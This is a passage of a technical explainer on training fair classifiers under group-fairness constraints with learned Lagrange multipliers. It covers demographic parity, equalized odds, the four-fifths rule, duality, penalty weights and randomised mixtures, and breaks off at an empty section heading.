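# Training fair classifiers with a learned Lagrange multiplier

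## Group fairness as a constraint on classifier training

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who won't, or scans that show a tumour and those that don't. Classifiers trained on past records can treat demographic groups very differently, approving one group far more often than another or making more mistakes about one group than another. Group fairness criteria measure such differences by comparing rates between groups. A developer can then set a limit on the measured difference and look for the most accurate classifier within that limit. One way to do this is to add a penalty for exceeding the limit to the training objective and adjust the penalty's weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training.

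A fairness constraint has to apply to the classifier's predictions, whichever columns it reads, because deleting the group label from the data is not enough. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn point out in *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) that the rest of a person's record is usually enough to infer the protected attribute (race, sex, religion, age) with high reliability.

### How a classifier learns

Income prediction is a common test task in this field. Each census record lists a person's features $x$, such as age, schooling, occupation and hours worked, and a label $y$, which is 1 if the person earns more than, say, 50,000 dollars a year and 0 if not. A neural network turns the features into a probability $p$ that the label is 1 by passing them through several layers, each a set of weighted sums followed by a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ in those sums. A cut-off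 then turns the probability into a decision, for example "high earner" whenever $p$ is above one half.

To adjust the weights, one needs a score for how wrong each probability is. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which equals $-\log p$ for an actual high earner and $-\log(1-p)$ for everyone else. A high earner to whom the network gives $p = 0.9$ adds a loss of about 0.11. At $p = 0.1$ the loss is about 2.30. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the weights that give the lowest average loss on the $N$ training records:

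$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's probability for person $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss.

No formula gives the best weights of a neural network directly, so training goes downhill in small steps. The gradient of the loss contains, for every weight, the rate at which the average loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Moving the weights a short way against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over every record before each step would be slow, and stochastic gradient descent uses a small random sample instead, the mini-batch:

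1. Draw $S$ records at random.
2. Compute the network's probability and the loss for each of them.
3. Average the $S$ gradients.
4. Move the weights a small distance against that average, then draw the next batch.

With 30,000 records and batches of $S = 500$, one pass through the data takes $B = 60$ batches. Random batches can stand in for the whole data set because their average loss, taken over many draws, equals the average loss in the whole data set. Any single step is noisy, but the errors cancel out over time.

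### Measuring unfairness on a table of counts

Suppose a trained classifier gives these results on 300 people. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 100 |
| Actual high earners | 80 | 20 |
| – predicted high | 64 | 12 |
| – predicted low | 16 | 8 |
| Actual low earners | 120 | 80 |
| – predicted high | 24 | 8 |
| – predicted low | 96 | 72 |
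| All predicted high | 88 | 20 |

"Predicted high" is the positive prediction, which could bring something desirable, such as an offer of credit. $\hat Y$ denotes the decision, $Y$ the true label and $A$ the group.

**Demographic parity** holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *FNNC*, a neural-network method for this kind of training, define it as independence of the prediction from the group:

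$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

In the table, the rates are 88/200 = 44% for men and 20/100 = 20% for women. The gap, men minus women, is 24 percentage points.

The meaning of a tolerance for that gap depends on which comparison it limits. Padala and Gujar's formal statement compares each group with the overall rate, here 108/300 = 36%, which puts women 16 points away and men 8. Their training formula compares the two groups directly and gives a gap of 24 points. From here on, "gap" means this direct difference. Rychener and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires the shares of the two groups scoring at or below a cut-off to differ by no more than the tolerance at every possible cut-off. A classifier that meets this standard stays within the tolerance even if someone later changes the cut-off.

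**Equalized odds** applies the same idea separately to people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and both values of } y$$

This amounts to equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates. The false-positive rate is the share of actual low earners whom the classifier calls high, which is 20% for men (24/120) and 10% for women (8/80). The false-negative rate is the share of actual high earners whom it calls low, which is 20% for men (16/80) and 40% for women (8/20). The gaps, men minus women, are +10 and −20 points, and both favour men. To get a single number, some researchers add the two absolute gaps (30 points here) and others take the larger (20). Padala and Gujar's batch formula divides the false positives by the size of the whole group instead of the number of actual low earners in it, which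 would shrink the first gap from 10 points to 4.

The **disparate impact ratio** is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's:

$$\min\left(\frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)}{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0)},\; \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0)}{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)}\right)$$

The ratio equals 1 under perfect parity. In the table it is 20/44, or about 0.45. It uses the same two rates as demographic parity, but a minimum ratio allows a gap proportional to the higher rate. A minimum of 0.8 allows a 10-point gap when the higher rate is 50% and only a 1-point gap when the higher rate is 5%.

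### The four-fifths rule

The usual limit on the ratio in this literature is 0.8, which comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies jointly adopted guidelines on hiring tests. Under these guidelines, the enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers. Rychener and colleagues describe the rule as a way of enforcing demographic parity, which is a little strong for a rule of thumb about evidence.

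Its legal standing became uncertain in 2026. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines were still in effect, but concluded that they are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The opinion singles out the EEOC regulations' duty to validate tests and their encouragement of affirmative action as unlawful. The EEOC then scheduled a final rule for November 2026 that would withdraw its interpretive guidelines from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposed withdrawal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

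Withdrawal would not end liability for disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) reports that some states have passed or proposed laws requiring employers to test AI hiring tools for discriminatory outcomes. These legal issues don't change the mathematics, in which 0.8 is just one possible setting, but a developer should not treat 0.8 as a federal guarantee of safety.

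### Why the criteria can conflict

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. In the table, it is 40% for men and 20% for women. When base rates differ, equalized odds and demographic parity conflict.

Suppose equalized odds holds exactly. Then the classifier catches the same fraction $t$ of actual high earners in both groups and wrongly flags the same fraction $f$ of actual low earners. A group with base rate $b$ receives positive predictions at the rate $bt + (1-b)f$. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's leaves

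$$\text{gap} = (b_{\text{men}} - b_{\text{women}})(t - f)$$

With unequal base rates, this is zero only if $t = f$, meaning that the classifier is useless because it flags high and low earners at the same rate. A decent classifier with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$ flags 38% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 0.63. Even a perfect classifier would flag 40% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.5, well short of four-fifths.

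Allowing a tolerance reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If equalized odds must hold exactly and the parity gap may reach 5 points, then by the formula $t - f$ can be at most 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. A classifier that flags half of the high earners would then have to flag at least a quarter of the low earners.

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) list a further criterion, sufficiency, in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. It requires a given prediction to be equally trustworthy whichever group the person belongs to. With $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$ in both groups, 84% of the men the classifier predicts to be high earners are high earners, compared with 67% of the women. Kliachkin and colleagues note that no classifier can in general minimise all of these kinds of unfairness at once.

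Padala and Gujar take differing base rates as a reason to prefer equalized odds. This is persuasive if the labels are correct, because equalized odds measures errors against the recorded labels. Rychener and colleagues point out that a label may itself be a biased proxy for what one wants to predict, as college grades might be for ability. In that case, matching error rates on the labels carries their bias into the decisions, and the case for demographic parity is stronger. The choice between the two criteria depends on how the data were produced and can't be made through optimisation.

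### The constrained problem

Developers can act on unfairness at three points. Pre-processing repairs the data before training, for instance by learning a version of the records that carries less information about group membership. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its decisions afterwards, for instance by moving the cut-off for one group. In-processing changes the training itself, and a fairness constraint belongs here:

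$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |g(\theta)| \le \varepsilon$$

The goal is to find the weights with the lowest average loss among those whose gap $g(\theta)$ is at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The violation is $|g(\theta)| - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 points, the classifier in the table has a violation of 19 points. One with a 3-point gap would have a violation of −2 points, so it would meet the constraint. For equalized odds, the limit applies to both error-rate gaps. For the ratio, the condition becomes $0.8 - \text{ratio} \le 0$, and the table's classifier misses it by about 0.35.

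A classifier can meet the constraint trivially by predicting "high earner" for everybody, which leaves no gap of any kind. Meeting it while keeping the loss low is harder. Because the constraint only removes candidate classifiers, the best loss on the training data can never improve and usually gets somewhat worse.

Each person's loss depends only on the network's probability for that person and their label, so a mini-batch can easily stand in for the full data. The fairness gap compares rates between groups, so it can't be computed from one record, or from a batch without women, because the women's rate would be zero divided by zero. One person's effect on the gap also depends on how many others share the group. In the table, switching one woman's prediction moves the gap by a full point, while switching one man's moves it by half a point. Padala and Gujar therefore compute their fairness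 measures on batches that contain people from all the groups.

A fairness gap computed by counting yes-or-no decisions usually has a gradient of zero, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no one's prediction. Padala and Gujar use the network's probabilities in place of the decisions, so the gap changes smoothly. Kliachkin and colleagues instead keep each group's average *loss* close to the mean across groups. This is also smooth, but it is a different standard of fairness. For example, the classifier in the table has similar error rates for men (20%) and women (16%), but it gives men positive predictions at more than twice the women's rate.

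Plain stochastic gradient descent minimizes only the average loss, so it does not enforce a fairness constraint. A step that lowers the loss may well widen the gap between groups, and the update has no term to correct this.

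## Turning a fairness constraint into a max-min problem

To make gradient descent respect the limit, the Lagrangian adds the violation to the loss at a price $\lambda$, the multiplier:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = f(\theta) + \lambda\, v(\theta), \qquad v(\theta) = |g(\theta)| - \varepsilon, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Here $f(\theta)$ is the average loss and $v(\theta)$ is the violation. Padala and Gujar train on a sum of this form, with cross-entropy as the loss. With a tolerance of 5 points and a multiplier of 2, a 24-point gap adds 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 to the loss, and a 3-point gap subtracts 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

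A network has far too many weights to follow by hand, but a problem with two numbers shows the mechanics. Let $a$ be the selection rate (the rate of positive predictions) for men and $b$ the rate for women. Suppose that a classifier trained for accuracy alone would select 60% of men and 20% of women, and that the loss grows with the squared distance from those rates. Men's rate may exceed women's by at most 10 points:

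$$\min_{a,b}\; (a-0.6)^2 + (b-0.2)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a - b \le 0.1$$

Without the limit, the loss is zero, the gap is 0.4 and the violation is 0.3. The Lagrangian is

$$L(a,b,\lambda) = (a-0.6)^2 + (b-0.2)^2 + \lambda\,(a-b-0.1)$$

### Maximising over the multiplier restores the constraint

Hold the weights fixed and look for the multiplier that makes the Lagrangian as large as possible. If the violation is positive, there is no largest value, because a bigger $\lambda$ always adds more. If the violation is zero or negative, a positive $\lambda$ can't add anything, so $\lambda = 0$ is a best choice and only the loss remains:

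$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\theta,\lambda) = \begin{cases} f(\theta) & \text{if } v(\theta) \le 0 \\ \infty & \text{if } v(\theta) > 0 \end{cases}$$

At $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, a multiplier of 10 gives a Lagrangian of 3 and a multiplier of 1,000 gives 300. At $a = b = 0.4$, the Lagrangian is $0.08 - 0.1\lambda$, which is highest at $\lambda = 0$.

Minimising this maximum over $\theta$ is therefore equivalent to the original constrained problem. The maximum is infinite for every classifier that breaks the limit and equals the loss for the rest. Padala and Gujar write their problem in this order, as $\min_\theta \max_\lambda L$. But computing the inner maximum exactly doesn't help in training, because it is infinite whether a classifier misses the limit slightly or by a lot, which leaves no gradient to follow.

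### Choosing the multiplier first

Swapping the order avoids the infinity. Fix a multiplier, find the weights that minimise the Lagrangian at that price, and only then look for the best multiplier. The minimum at each price is the dual function, and maximising it is the dual problem:

$$q(\lambda) = \min_\theta L(\theta,\lambda), \qquad \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\, q(\lambda)$$

For the two rates, setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives $a = 0.6 - \lambda/2$ and $b = 0.2 + \lambda/2$. The gap is then $0.4 - \lambda$ and the loss is $\lambda^2/2$, so

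$$q(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^2}{2} + \lambda\,(0.3 - \lambda) = 0.3\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{2}$$

| λ | a | b | Loss | Violation | q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| **0.3** | **0.45** | **0.35** | **0.045** | **0** | **0.045** |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.080 | −0.1 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.180 | −0.3 | 0 |

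The dual function peaks at $\lambda = 0.3$, where $a = 0.45$, $b = 0.35$ and the loss is 0.045. Solving the constrained problem directly gives the same answer, because (0.45, 0.35) is the point on the line $a - b = 0.1$ closest to (0.6, 0.2).

**The dual value never exceeds the constrained optimum.** Let $\theta^*$ be the weights with the lowest loss among those that meet the constraint. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

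$$q(\lambda) \;\le\; f(\theta^*) + \lambda\, v(\theta^*) \;\le\; f(\theta^*)$$

The first inequality holds because $q(\lambda)$ is the minimum over all weights, including $\theta^*$. The second holds because $\lambda \ge 0$ and $v(\theta^*) \le 0$. This result, called weak duality, applies to any network because it doesn't depend on the shape of the loss.

Weak duality can limit how far a solution's loss is from the best possible loss, even when the best solution is unknown. Suppose a developer has reached $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, which meets the limit with a loss of 0.05. Since $q(0.2) = 0.04$, the best possible loss lies between 0.04 and 0.05. For a network, finding such a lower bound requires the minimum of the Lagrangian over all weights. Training finds a low value, but it may be above that minimum, so it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

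The bound applies to the Lagrangian, not to the loss by itself. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, state it for the loss at the weights that minimise the Lagrangian. That is wrong when the violation is signed. In the table, the loss at $\lambda = 0.4$ is 0.08, which is above the constrained optimum of 0.045. The statement holds for their alternative formulation, which replaces the violation with $\max(0, v)$, so a negative violation does not lower the Lagrangian.

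**The dual function is concave whatever the network.** For fixed weights, the Lagrangian is a straight line in $\lambda$, with height $f(\theta)$ at zero and slope $v(\theta)$. So for any two multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and any fraction $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$q\big(t\lambda_1 + (1-t)\lambda_2\big) = \min_\theta \big[\,t\,L(\theta,\lambda_1) + (1-t)\,L(\theta,\lambda_2)\big] \;\ge\; t\,q(\lambda_1) + (1-t)\,q(\lambda_2)$$

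The inequality holds because the left side uses one set of weights to minimise the sum of both terms, while the right side minimises each term separately. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so finding the best multiplier is the easy part of the problem. The hard part is minimising over the weights inside $q$.

*Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Iancu, 2025), describes the two orders as orders of play in a game. One player picks the weights to minimize the Lagrangian, and the other picks the multiplier to maximize it. The player who moves second has the advantage of knowing the other's choice, and the duality gap is the size of that advantage.

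In the two-rate problem, the duality gap is zero. At $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.35$, the violation is zero, so changing the multiplier does not change the Lagrangian, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ no other rates give a lower Lagrangian. These rates and this multiplier form a saddle point, where neither player gains by changing its choice. A saddle point is certain to exist when the loss and the constraint are convex (bowl-shaped), the constrained problem has a solution, and some point lies strictly inside the limit, as $a = b = 0.4$ does here. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so swapping the minimum and maximum can change the resulting value.

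### The multiplier as a price

The best multiplier also tells a developer what the limit costs. With a general tolerance $\varepsilon$ in place of 0.1, the best multiplier is $0.4 - \varepsilon$ and the lowest loss is

$$p(\varepsilon) = \frac{(0.4-\varepsilon)^2}{2}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\varepsilon} = -(0.4-\varepsilon) = -\lambda^*$$

So $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the tolerance increases. At a tolerance of 0.1 it is 0.3, so raising the tolerance by one percentage point should reduce the loss by about 0.003. The exact reduction is 0.00295.

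For larger changes, the price is a one-sided guide. Loosening the tolerance by $u$ subtracts $\lambda u$ from every Lagrangian and therefore from the dual function. Applying weak duality to the loosened problem gives

$$p(\varepsilon + u) \;\ge\; q(\lambda^*) - \lambda^* u \;=\; p(\varepsilon) - \lambda^* u$$

The final equality requires a zero duality gap. Stanford's *Duality*, a set of slides by Boyd and Vandenberghe, uses this inequality to show that the slope of $p$ is exactly $-\lambda^*$ wherever $p$ is differentiable, because the inequality holds for both positive and negative $u$. Loosening the constraint lowers the optimal value by at most $\lambda^*$ times the change in the limit, and tightening it raises the optimal value by at least that much. For example, moving the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the optimal value by 0.025, within the bound of 0.03, and moving it from 0.1 to 0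 raises the optimal value by 0.035.

A limit that doesn't affect the solution has a multiplier of zero. With a tolerance of 0.5, the accurate rates of 0.6 and 0.2 already comply, the dual function becomes $-0.1\lambda - \lambda^2/2$, and the best multiplier is 0. In general, when the duality gap is zero, either the multiplier or the violation is zero at the solution, a rule known as complementary slackness.

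Some experimental evidence supports reading a learned multiplier as a measure of how much its constraint affects the optimised objective. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) predicted multipliers for constraints on individual data samples, then imposed constraints on samples not used in training and measured the effect on the objective. Constraints with larger predicted multipliers tended to raise it more. This pattern was clear on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and weaker on FLORA-Bench, a more varied benchmark where one constraint's effect can depend on which others are in place. The evidence is indirect because neither test involved group fairness.

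### One absolute limit or two one-sided limits

The two-rate problem limits the gap in one direction, but a parity limit normally runs both ways, $|a - b| \le 0.1$. Padala and Gujar keep the absolute value and use one multiplier. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, instead split each parity condition into two one-sided limits, each with its own multiplier. A developer can then choose a different tolerance for each direction. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses the same split with a common tolerance. For two groups, the Lagrangian becomes

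$$L = f + \lambda_+(g - \varepsilon) + \lambda_-(-g - \varepsilon) = f + (\lambda_+ - \lambda_-)\,g - (\lambda_+ + \lambda_-)\,\varepsilon$$

Both versions lead to the same solution. The gap can't be +0.1 and −0.1 at once, so only one limit binds, and the multipliers end at $\lambda_+ = 0.3$ and $\lambda_- = 0$. The multiplier in the absolute version also ends at 0.3.

The absolute-value constraint and the one-sided limit behave differently if the multiplier goes too high. Suppose it reaches 0.6. With the absolute value, the rates stop at $a = b = 0.4$, because moving away from equality in either direction would increase $|a-b|$. The violation is then $-\varepsilon = -0.1$, its lowest possible value. With the one-sided limit, the rates move on to 0.3 and 0.5, and the violation is −0.3. Since the dual step changes the multiplier in proportion to the violation, the one-sided multiplier starts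 to fall three times as fast. Meanwhile, women's rate is 20 points above men's, which breaks the opposite limit and makes $\lambda_-$ rise.

If the tolerance is zero, the absolute version has a worse problem. The violation is then $|g|$, which is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall. *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2020) uses this form. The $\max(0, v)$ version that Fioretto and colleagues offer has the same problem at any tolerance.

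In the two-rate problem, a multiplier that never falls does not harm the solution, because every value from 0.4 upwards gives $a = b = 0.4$. But a network in training rarely has a gap of exactly zero, so its multiplier keeps rising slowly throughout training. Its final value then depends on the length of training as well as on how much fairness raises the loss.

One fix is to write zero tolerance as an equation, $a - b = 0$. Iancu notes that the multiplier of an equality constraint can be positive or negative. This multiplier replaces $\lambda_+ - \lambda_-$. It rises when men's rate is higher and falls when women's rate is higher. For the two rates, it settles at 0.4, with a loss of 0.08.

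Tran and colleagues keep the absolute value and cap the multiplier at a preset maximum. Agarwal and colleagues also cap theirs, by limiting the sum of all multipliers. A cap can change the problem, though. If the multiplier can't exceed $C$, the inner maximum is no longer infinite:

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le C} \big[f(\theta) + \lambda\, v(\theta)\big] = f(\theta) + C \max(0,\, v(\theta))$$

In the two-rate problem, capping the multiplier at 0.3 or higher does not change the solution, but a cap of 0.2 gives rates of 0.5 and 0.3, twice the permitted gap. In effect, the developer accepts at most 0.2 of extra loss per unit reduction in the gap and tolerates any unfairness that would take more than that to remove. Sometimes this is deliberate. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which constrains the model separately on each data sample, shows that restricting the multipliers relaxes the constraints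 on a limited subset of samples. In its polynomial-fitting experiment, this gave smoother curves that generalised better. But if the limit on the fairness gap is a legal one, a cap low enough to change the solution leaves the model non-compliant.

### Constraints or fixed penalty weights

Many developers skip the dual problem and add the gap to the loss with a fixed weight $c$, train, and look at the result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. In the two-rate problem, a weight of 0.3 gives exactly the right answer, but we only know to use 0.3 after solving the problem.

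The weight also depends on details unrelated to the fairness target. Doubling the loss raises the correct weight from 0.3 to 0.6. If new data shift men's preferred rate from 0.6 to 0.7, a weight of 0.3 produces a 20-point gap instead of a 10-point one. The tolerance of 0.1 means the same thing in both cases. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the main reason for preferring constraints. For instance, a requirement to find 80% of the actual positives in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are. Penalty weights for several goals can interact in unexpected ways, especially when the goals refer to different data sets.

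Finding the right penalty weight takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues looked for one that would leave half of a digit-recognition network's connections active. Their first two weights left 84.5% and 25.3% active, and they needed five more complete training runs to reach 50.5%. This trial and error is a slow way of solving the dual problem, since each run tests one value of the multiplier. In a separate sweep, none of their 20 penalty weights met the target set for a small classifier, although the learned multiplier ended at 1.83, between two of the weights they had tried.

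For some problems, no penalty weight gives the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is $x = \pi/6$, where the loss is about 0.87. The penalised sum $\cos x + c \sin x$ is concave over this range, so its lowest point is always at one end. Any $c$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, and any $c$ above 1 gives $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is well below the limit but the loss rises to 1. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that a penalised problem is an exact reformulation of the constrained one only if a suitable multiplier exists, and is otherwise a tunable substitute.

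This example is a weaker case for learned multipliers than it looks. The dual function consists of the same penalised minima, and here it peaks at 0.5, far below the true optimum of 0.87. Ramirez and colleagues do recover the right $x$ at every limit they tried, but only with a damped multiplier update. The plain update oscillates or gets stuck at one end.

Their remaining argument is that a constraint makes developers more accountable, because lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, while raising a tolerance from 5 points to 10 is a visible change of policy. This seems right, but the accountability comes more from stating a target than from the optimisation method. A developer who publishes a target and the measured gap gets much of the same benefit with either method.

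If the aim is to shrink the gap as far as accuracy reasonably allows, rather than to meet a target, any threshold would be arbitrary, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may then describe the problem better. Penalties also fit ordinary training code and avoid the oscillation that multipliers can cause. Neither method guarantees that a gap measured in training will be the same for new people.

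Squared penalties can work well if the accurate classifier is already nearly fair. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) argues that moderate weights are enough when the true multipliers are small, though it warns that its large-sample theory may not carry over to deep learning. For the two rates, adding $\rho\,(a-b)^2$ leaves a gap of $0.4/(1+2\rho)$, or about 13 points at $\rho = 1$. The same weight would leave only 1.3 points if the accurate rates differed by 4 points instead of 40, but developers need a fairness constraint most when the accurate classifier is far from fair.

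A stronger option is to penalise only the excess over the limit, $c\,\max(0, v)$. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their criticism. A range of weights now works instead of a single value. Any weight above 0.3 solves the two-rate problem exactly, and any weight above about 1.73 solves the cosine problem, which no weighted sum can solve. The developer still has to guess a weight that is high enough, and guessing far too high makes training harder. The full weight switches on as soon as the limit is crossed, so gradient steps can keep jumping from one side of the limit to the other.

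## When solving the dual problem solves the original one

In the two-rate problem, the dual function peaked at exactly the constrained optimum. The two values can differ when the choice of classifiers is limited. Suppose a developer has only two models to choose from and allows a gap of at most 0.10. The error rate serves as the loss:

| | Error | Gap | Violation | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
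| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.20λ |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.10λ |

Only model 2 meets the limit, so the best single model has an error of 0.20. At each multiplier λ, the dual function is the smaller of the two models' Lagrangians, which is model 1's below λ = 1/3 and model 2's above it. The dual function therefore peaks at λ = 1/3, where both Lagrangians equal about 0.167. This is about 0.033 below 0.20, and that difference is the duality gap.

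The best multiplier doesn't determine which model to use. At λ = 1/3 the two models have the same Lagrangian value, so training could return model 1, whose gap is three times the limit. Just below 1/3, training returns model 1, and its positive violation raises the multiplier. Once the multiplier passes 1/3, training returns model 2, and its negative violation lowers the multiplier again, so the multiplier stays near 1/3 while the model keeps switching.

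The same thing can happen when the weights vary continuously. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) illustrates a problem whose weights can lie anywhere in a rectangle. The loss is concave, so the Lagrangian is lowest at a corner whatever the multiplier. All four corners break the limits, so there is no saddle point for training to find.

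Randomising over several models closes the duality gap, and a sufficiently flexible network nearly closes it. (A further option, which *AL-CoLe* (2025) applies to constrained learning, is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds an extra penalty on the violation.)

### Drawing a model at random

A randomised classifier draws one of several models for each decision. If it draws model 1 with probability $q$, its error is $0.10q + 0.20(1-q)$ and its gap is $0.30q$. The limit on this gap means $q$ can be at most 1/3, so the lowest possible error is 0.167. This equals the dual value, so the duality gap is now zero.

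The draw has to happen separately for each decision, because drawing once and using the result for everybody would leave a 30-point gap a third of the time.

Mixing works because error rates and selection rates are averages over people. The mixture's rates are therefore weighted averages of the models' rates, so the Lagrangian is linear in the mixing probabilities and choosing those probabilities is a convex problem. Averaging the weights of two networks instead produces a third network, whose error and gap need not be averages of the originals'. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, note that averaging the successive solutions is enough in convex problems, whereas guarantees for non-convex problems typically rely on randomising over those solutions.

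A mixture can even achieve a lower loss than the best single solution. In the earlier cosine problem, the best single $x$ had a loss of about 0.87 and the dual function peaked at 0.5. Choosing $x = 0$ or $x = \pi/2$ with equal probability gives an average $\sin x$ of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average loss of 0.5. The mixture does better because it solves an easier problem, in which the constraint only has to hold on average. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example for demographic parity. In it, only two deterministic classifiers satisfy parity. Each gives everyone the same answer and is wrong half the time. A randomised classifier satisfies parity with an error of 3/8.

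The disparate impact ratio doesn't average this way, but a developer can rewrite the four-fifths condition as 0.8 × the higher rate − the lower rate ≤ 0, whose left side does. Agarwal and colleagues handle any condition that is linear in such rates, as long as the classifier doesn't affect which people each rate is calculated over. This covers demographic parity and equalized odds, but not criteria such as sufficiency, which compares people who received the same prediction.

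### Finding the mixture by playing a game

Agarwal and colleagues find the mixture by repeatedly playing the game between the classifier and the multipliers. Each one-sided limit $k$ has a score $s_k$, which starts at zero, and the multipliers add up to less than a cap $C$:

$$\lambda_k = C\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the multipliers from the scores.
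2. Train a classifier that minimises the Lagrangian at those multipliers.
3. Form a mixture in which every classifier so far is equally likely, and average the multipliers so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than a chosen amount $\delta$ by deviating from these averages.
4. Raise each score by a step size $\eta$ times the new classifier's violation of that limit, or lower it if the violation is negative.

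This is the exponentiated-gradient method. The multipliers depend exponentially on the scores, so repeated violations of one constraint quickly shift most of the available multiplier weight to it.

Step 2 is ordinary classification with a weight on each record. The earlier table has 200 men and 100 women. With a limit on the men's rate minus the women's and a multiplier $\lambda$ of 1/3, each positive prediction for a man counts as an extra 0.5 errors ($\lambda$ divided by men's share of the data). Each positive prediction for a woman takes one error ($\lambda$ divided by women's share) off the total.

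| | Cost of predicting low | Cost of predicting high | Better prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, high earner | 1 | 0.5 | High | 0.5 |
| Man, low earner | 0 | 1.5 | Low | 1.5 |
| Woman, high earner | 1 | −1 | High | 2 |
| Woman, low earner | 0 | 0 | Either | 0 |

Each record's weight is the difference between the losses for its two possible predictions. At the current multiplier, predicting that a low-earning woman is a high earner adds no net loss, so those records have zero weight and drop out of training. With a higher multiplier, "high" would become the better prediction for them. Any training program that accepts weighted records can carry out this step without any changes for fairness.

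Let $K$ be the number of one-sided limits and $\rho$ the largest amount by which any single classifier can violate one. After $t$ rounds, the most that either player could gain is at most

$$\frac{C\log(K+1)}{\eta t} + \eta\rho^2 C$$

With a suitable step size, the game therefore reaches the target $\delta$ within $4\rho^2C^2\log(K+1)/\delta^2$ rounds. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of limits $K$, but with the square of the cap $C$. A low cap speeds up convergence but weakens the fairness guarantee, since the remaining violation on the training data can be as large as $(1+2\delta)/C$. If the violation of some limit were larger, setting that limit's multiplier to $C$ would add a penalty too large for any reduction in error to offset.

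For demographic parity between two groups, with $\delta = 0.01$, a cap of 100 is needed to guarantee a violation of at most about one percentage point. The worst-case bound is then about 2.6 billion rounds, each with a complete training run. Agarwal and colleagues must have needed far fewer, because they ran the algorithm on four data sets at a range of tolerances. The bound therefore shows that the method converges, but it doesn't help estimate how much training will be needed in practice.

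The guarantee also assumes that step 2 finds the best classifier in the family every time. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees. The assumption is harder to justify for a neural network.

### How many models a mixture needs

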